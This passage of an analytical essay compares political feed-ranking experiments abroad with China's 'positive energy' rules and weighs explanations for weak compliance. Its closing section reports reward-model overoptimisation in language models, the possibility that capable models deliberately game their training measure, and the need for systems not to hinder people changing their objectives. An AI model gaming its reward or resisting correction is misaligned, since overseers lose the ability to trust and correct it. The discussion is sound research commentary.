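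| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months | Gap in warmth between own and other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100 | Per day, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X |
| Northwestern University | 2,000 people, eight weeks | Less toxic content than the engagement feed | No significant difference in posting, liking or sharing |

Piccardi and colleagues' engagement result changed between the preprint and the version in *Science*. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

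Even so, the drop in use looks small. People in the *Science* study had X open for about 44 minutes a day on average. If the users in the six-month study were similar, 0.32 minutes is less than 1% of their time. This suggests that adding a value to a ranking doesn't always drive people away. Zhang Yiming said viewing fell sharply in the tests at Toutiao, but ByteDance was promoting worthy subjects in those tests, not demoting hostile posts.

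The added news is the closest of these treatments to a Chinese list of approved sources, although its outlets held varied political views. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the larger effects in the study. The researchers had designed it to increase knowledge of the news, but they detected no increase. It also lowered people's ratings of their experience on the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant and that inserted posts may have displaced ones people valued. On Bluesky, by contrast, users of the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement feed did.

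These studies have limitations. Bluesky's users lean left, and the six-month experiment covered only desktop computers. Only 3,739 people answered the experiment's final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

For a comparison with China, the main gap in the experiments abroad is that creators had no reason to respond, because a few thousand people with a browser extension won't change what anyone posts. Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, creators would make more constructive content and the benefits would grow. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, its own account of the work, the team hopes that journalists and politicians would adapt too. Staged rescues suggest that politicians might instead learn to write whatever a classifier scores as compassionate. The experiments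 abroad measured a change of ranking without any gaming, so they are hard to compare with China, where gaming is common but no change of ranking has been published.

### Bad specification, weak incentives or useful vagueness?

The Chinese record has at least three plausible explanations, and each would lead to a different remedy.

Officials may have specified the value badly. They never defined positive energy, so platforms used proxies such as the source of an article or the reactions of viewers. Xi's demand for clear, recognisable standards fits this explanation. If it is right, platforms should comply better where the rules become clearer. The micro-drama grades of November 2026 provide a test, because some of the same companies also run feeds of ungraded clips. If grade C dramas disappear from prominent positions while trivial clips stay, that would suggest clarity matters, although regulators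 may also be watching micro-dramas more closely. Some of the faults that inspectors found in Shanghai count against this explanation, because they concerned the clearest items on the official checklist.

Alternatively, the platforms may have understood the rule well enough but had weak reasons to follow it. The fines in the Provisions are small and don't cover the positive-energy duty. If weak incentives were the problem, better definitions would change little, because the recommenders are already doing what their owners want. There is some evidence for this from the state's own news apps, whose editors said they gave public welfare more weight and didn't need advertising money. The best test would be to increase the penalties sharply without changing the wording. If feeds changed soon afterwards, incentives were the obstacle. The draft rules for minors won't settle the question, because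 they raise the fines and make the duties more precise at the same time.

The vagueness may also suit the regulator. A company that doesn't know exactly what the rule allows will be more cautious than it needs to be, and officials can change what they allow without rewriting the rule. Douyin's rules on people who profit from scandals, for example, go further than the law requires. Records showing that officials considered a definition of positive energy and rejected it would be strong evidence for this explanation. So would a fall in removals of borderline clips after a clear standard appeared. Xi's speech is evidence against it, but only if the standards he asked for are written down and bind officials as well as companies.

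Weak incentives and useful vagueness can both be right as explanations, but for different duties: the first implies that companies do too little, the second that they do too much. A harmful clip can bring a summons or a halt to updates, whereas nobody will notice if a personalised feed has one too few videos of rescues. A company in that position would remove too many clips and promote too few. ByteDance's 2018 promises roughly fit this pattern.

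*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that specifying an objective for a machine is closely related to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. The CAC has this problem with Douyin, and Douyin has it with its recommender, so an error at either level could produce the same feed.

### Whose values?

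In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the "principal" whose goals the machine should serve can be a user, a designer or a company. The mathematics is the same in each case, and it does not require the principal's goals to be good for anyone else. Suppose the first column of the two-attribute table stood for approved content instead of viewing. A government that cared only about approved content would consider the bottom row a complete success, even though users' well-being had fallen to zero.

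Promoting positive energy perfectly would not show that a platform served its users. A feed full of videos about firefighters and free of complaints about unpaid overtime could meet every official target, while nurses who were owed overtime pay never learned that others had claimed theirs. To find out whether users benefit, someone would have to ask them, or offer them a choice of feeds and see which they kept, rather than count positive clips.

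Feed ranking can have political as well as personal effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such political effects, so the influence of ranking seems to depend on the platform. Even so, a government that can influence ranking may sometimes be able to change political opinions.

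Researchers who re-rank feeds to reduce hostility are also choosing values for other people. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Their participants agreed to take part and could remove the extension, and the team published its finding that users' experience had got slightly worse. Chinese users have no right to refuse approved content, and the platforms publish no comparable result. But if an American company adopted one of these rankings for everybody, its users might not get a say either. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, reports an experiment with two other rankings and raises the same question of which values platforms should support.

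Ranking by engagement favours some values over others. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), values with a personal focus appeared more strongly in participants' engagement-ranked feeds than values with a social focus (average scores of 4.14 and 1.55). When participants chose the values to rank by, the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the engagement order.

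Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a tool that makes this kind of choice practical. Users can combine 78 values from the research literature to reorder their X feeds as they browse. In studies with 12 and 257 people, users' needs differed enough to require a large library of values. This approach avoids a single official list, but people have to find the tool and keep using it, and hardly anyone seems to open the cocoon tools that Chinese users already have. Users' combined choices also may not be good for society, since users in the Twitter study mostly chose to hear less from the other side.

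### Language models and other optimisers

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart's law matters more as optimisers grow more powerful, and so is especially critical for artificial intelligence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies their categories to language models trained with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training the language model to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better, just as rewarding saves and replays can produce clips that people save and replay for reasons other than quality.

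The comparison is weaker for deliberate gaming, because human creators manipulate the measure in a feed, whereas the model under training would have to do so in a language model. The 2022 paper says its results probably don't capture such gaming, because its models weren't capable enough. It also says that it is entirely plausible that later systems will be, and that its results might then break down.

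Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell link recommenders to AI systems in general. Their remedy of repeated correction also requires that the system not hinder people who want to change its objective. The CAC can at least order a company to stop updating its feed, and a recommender has no way to resist.
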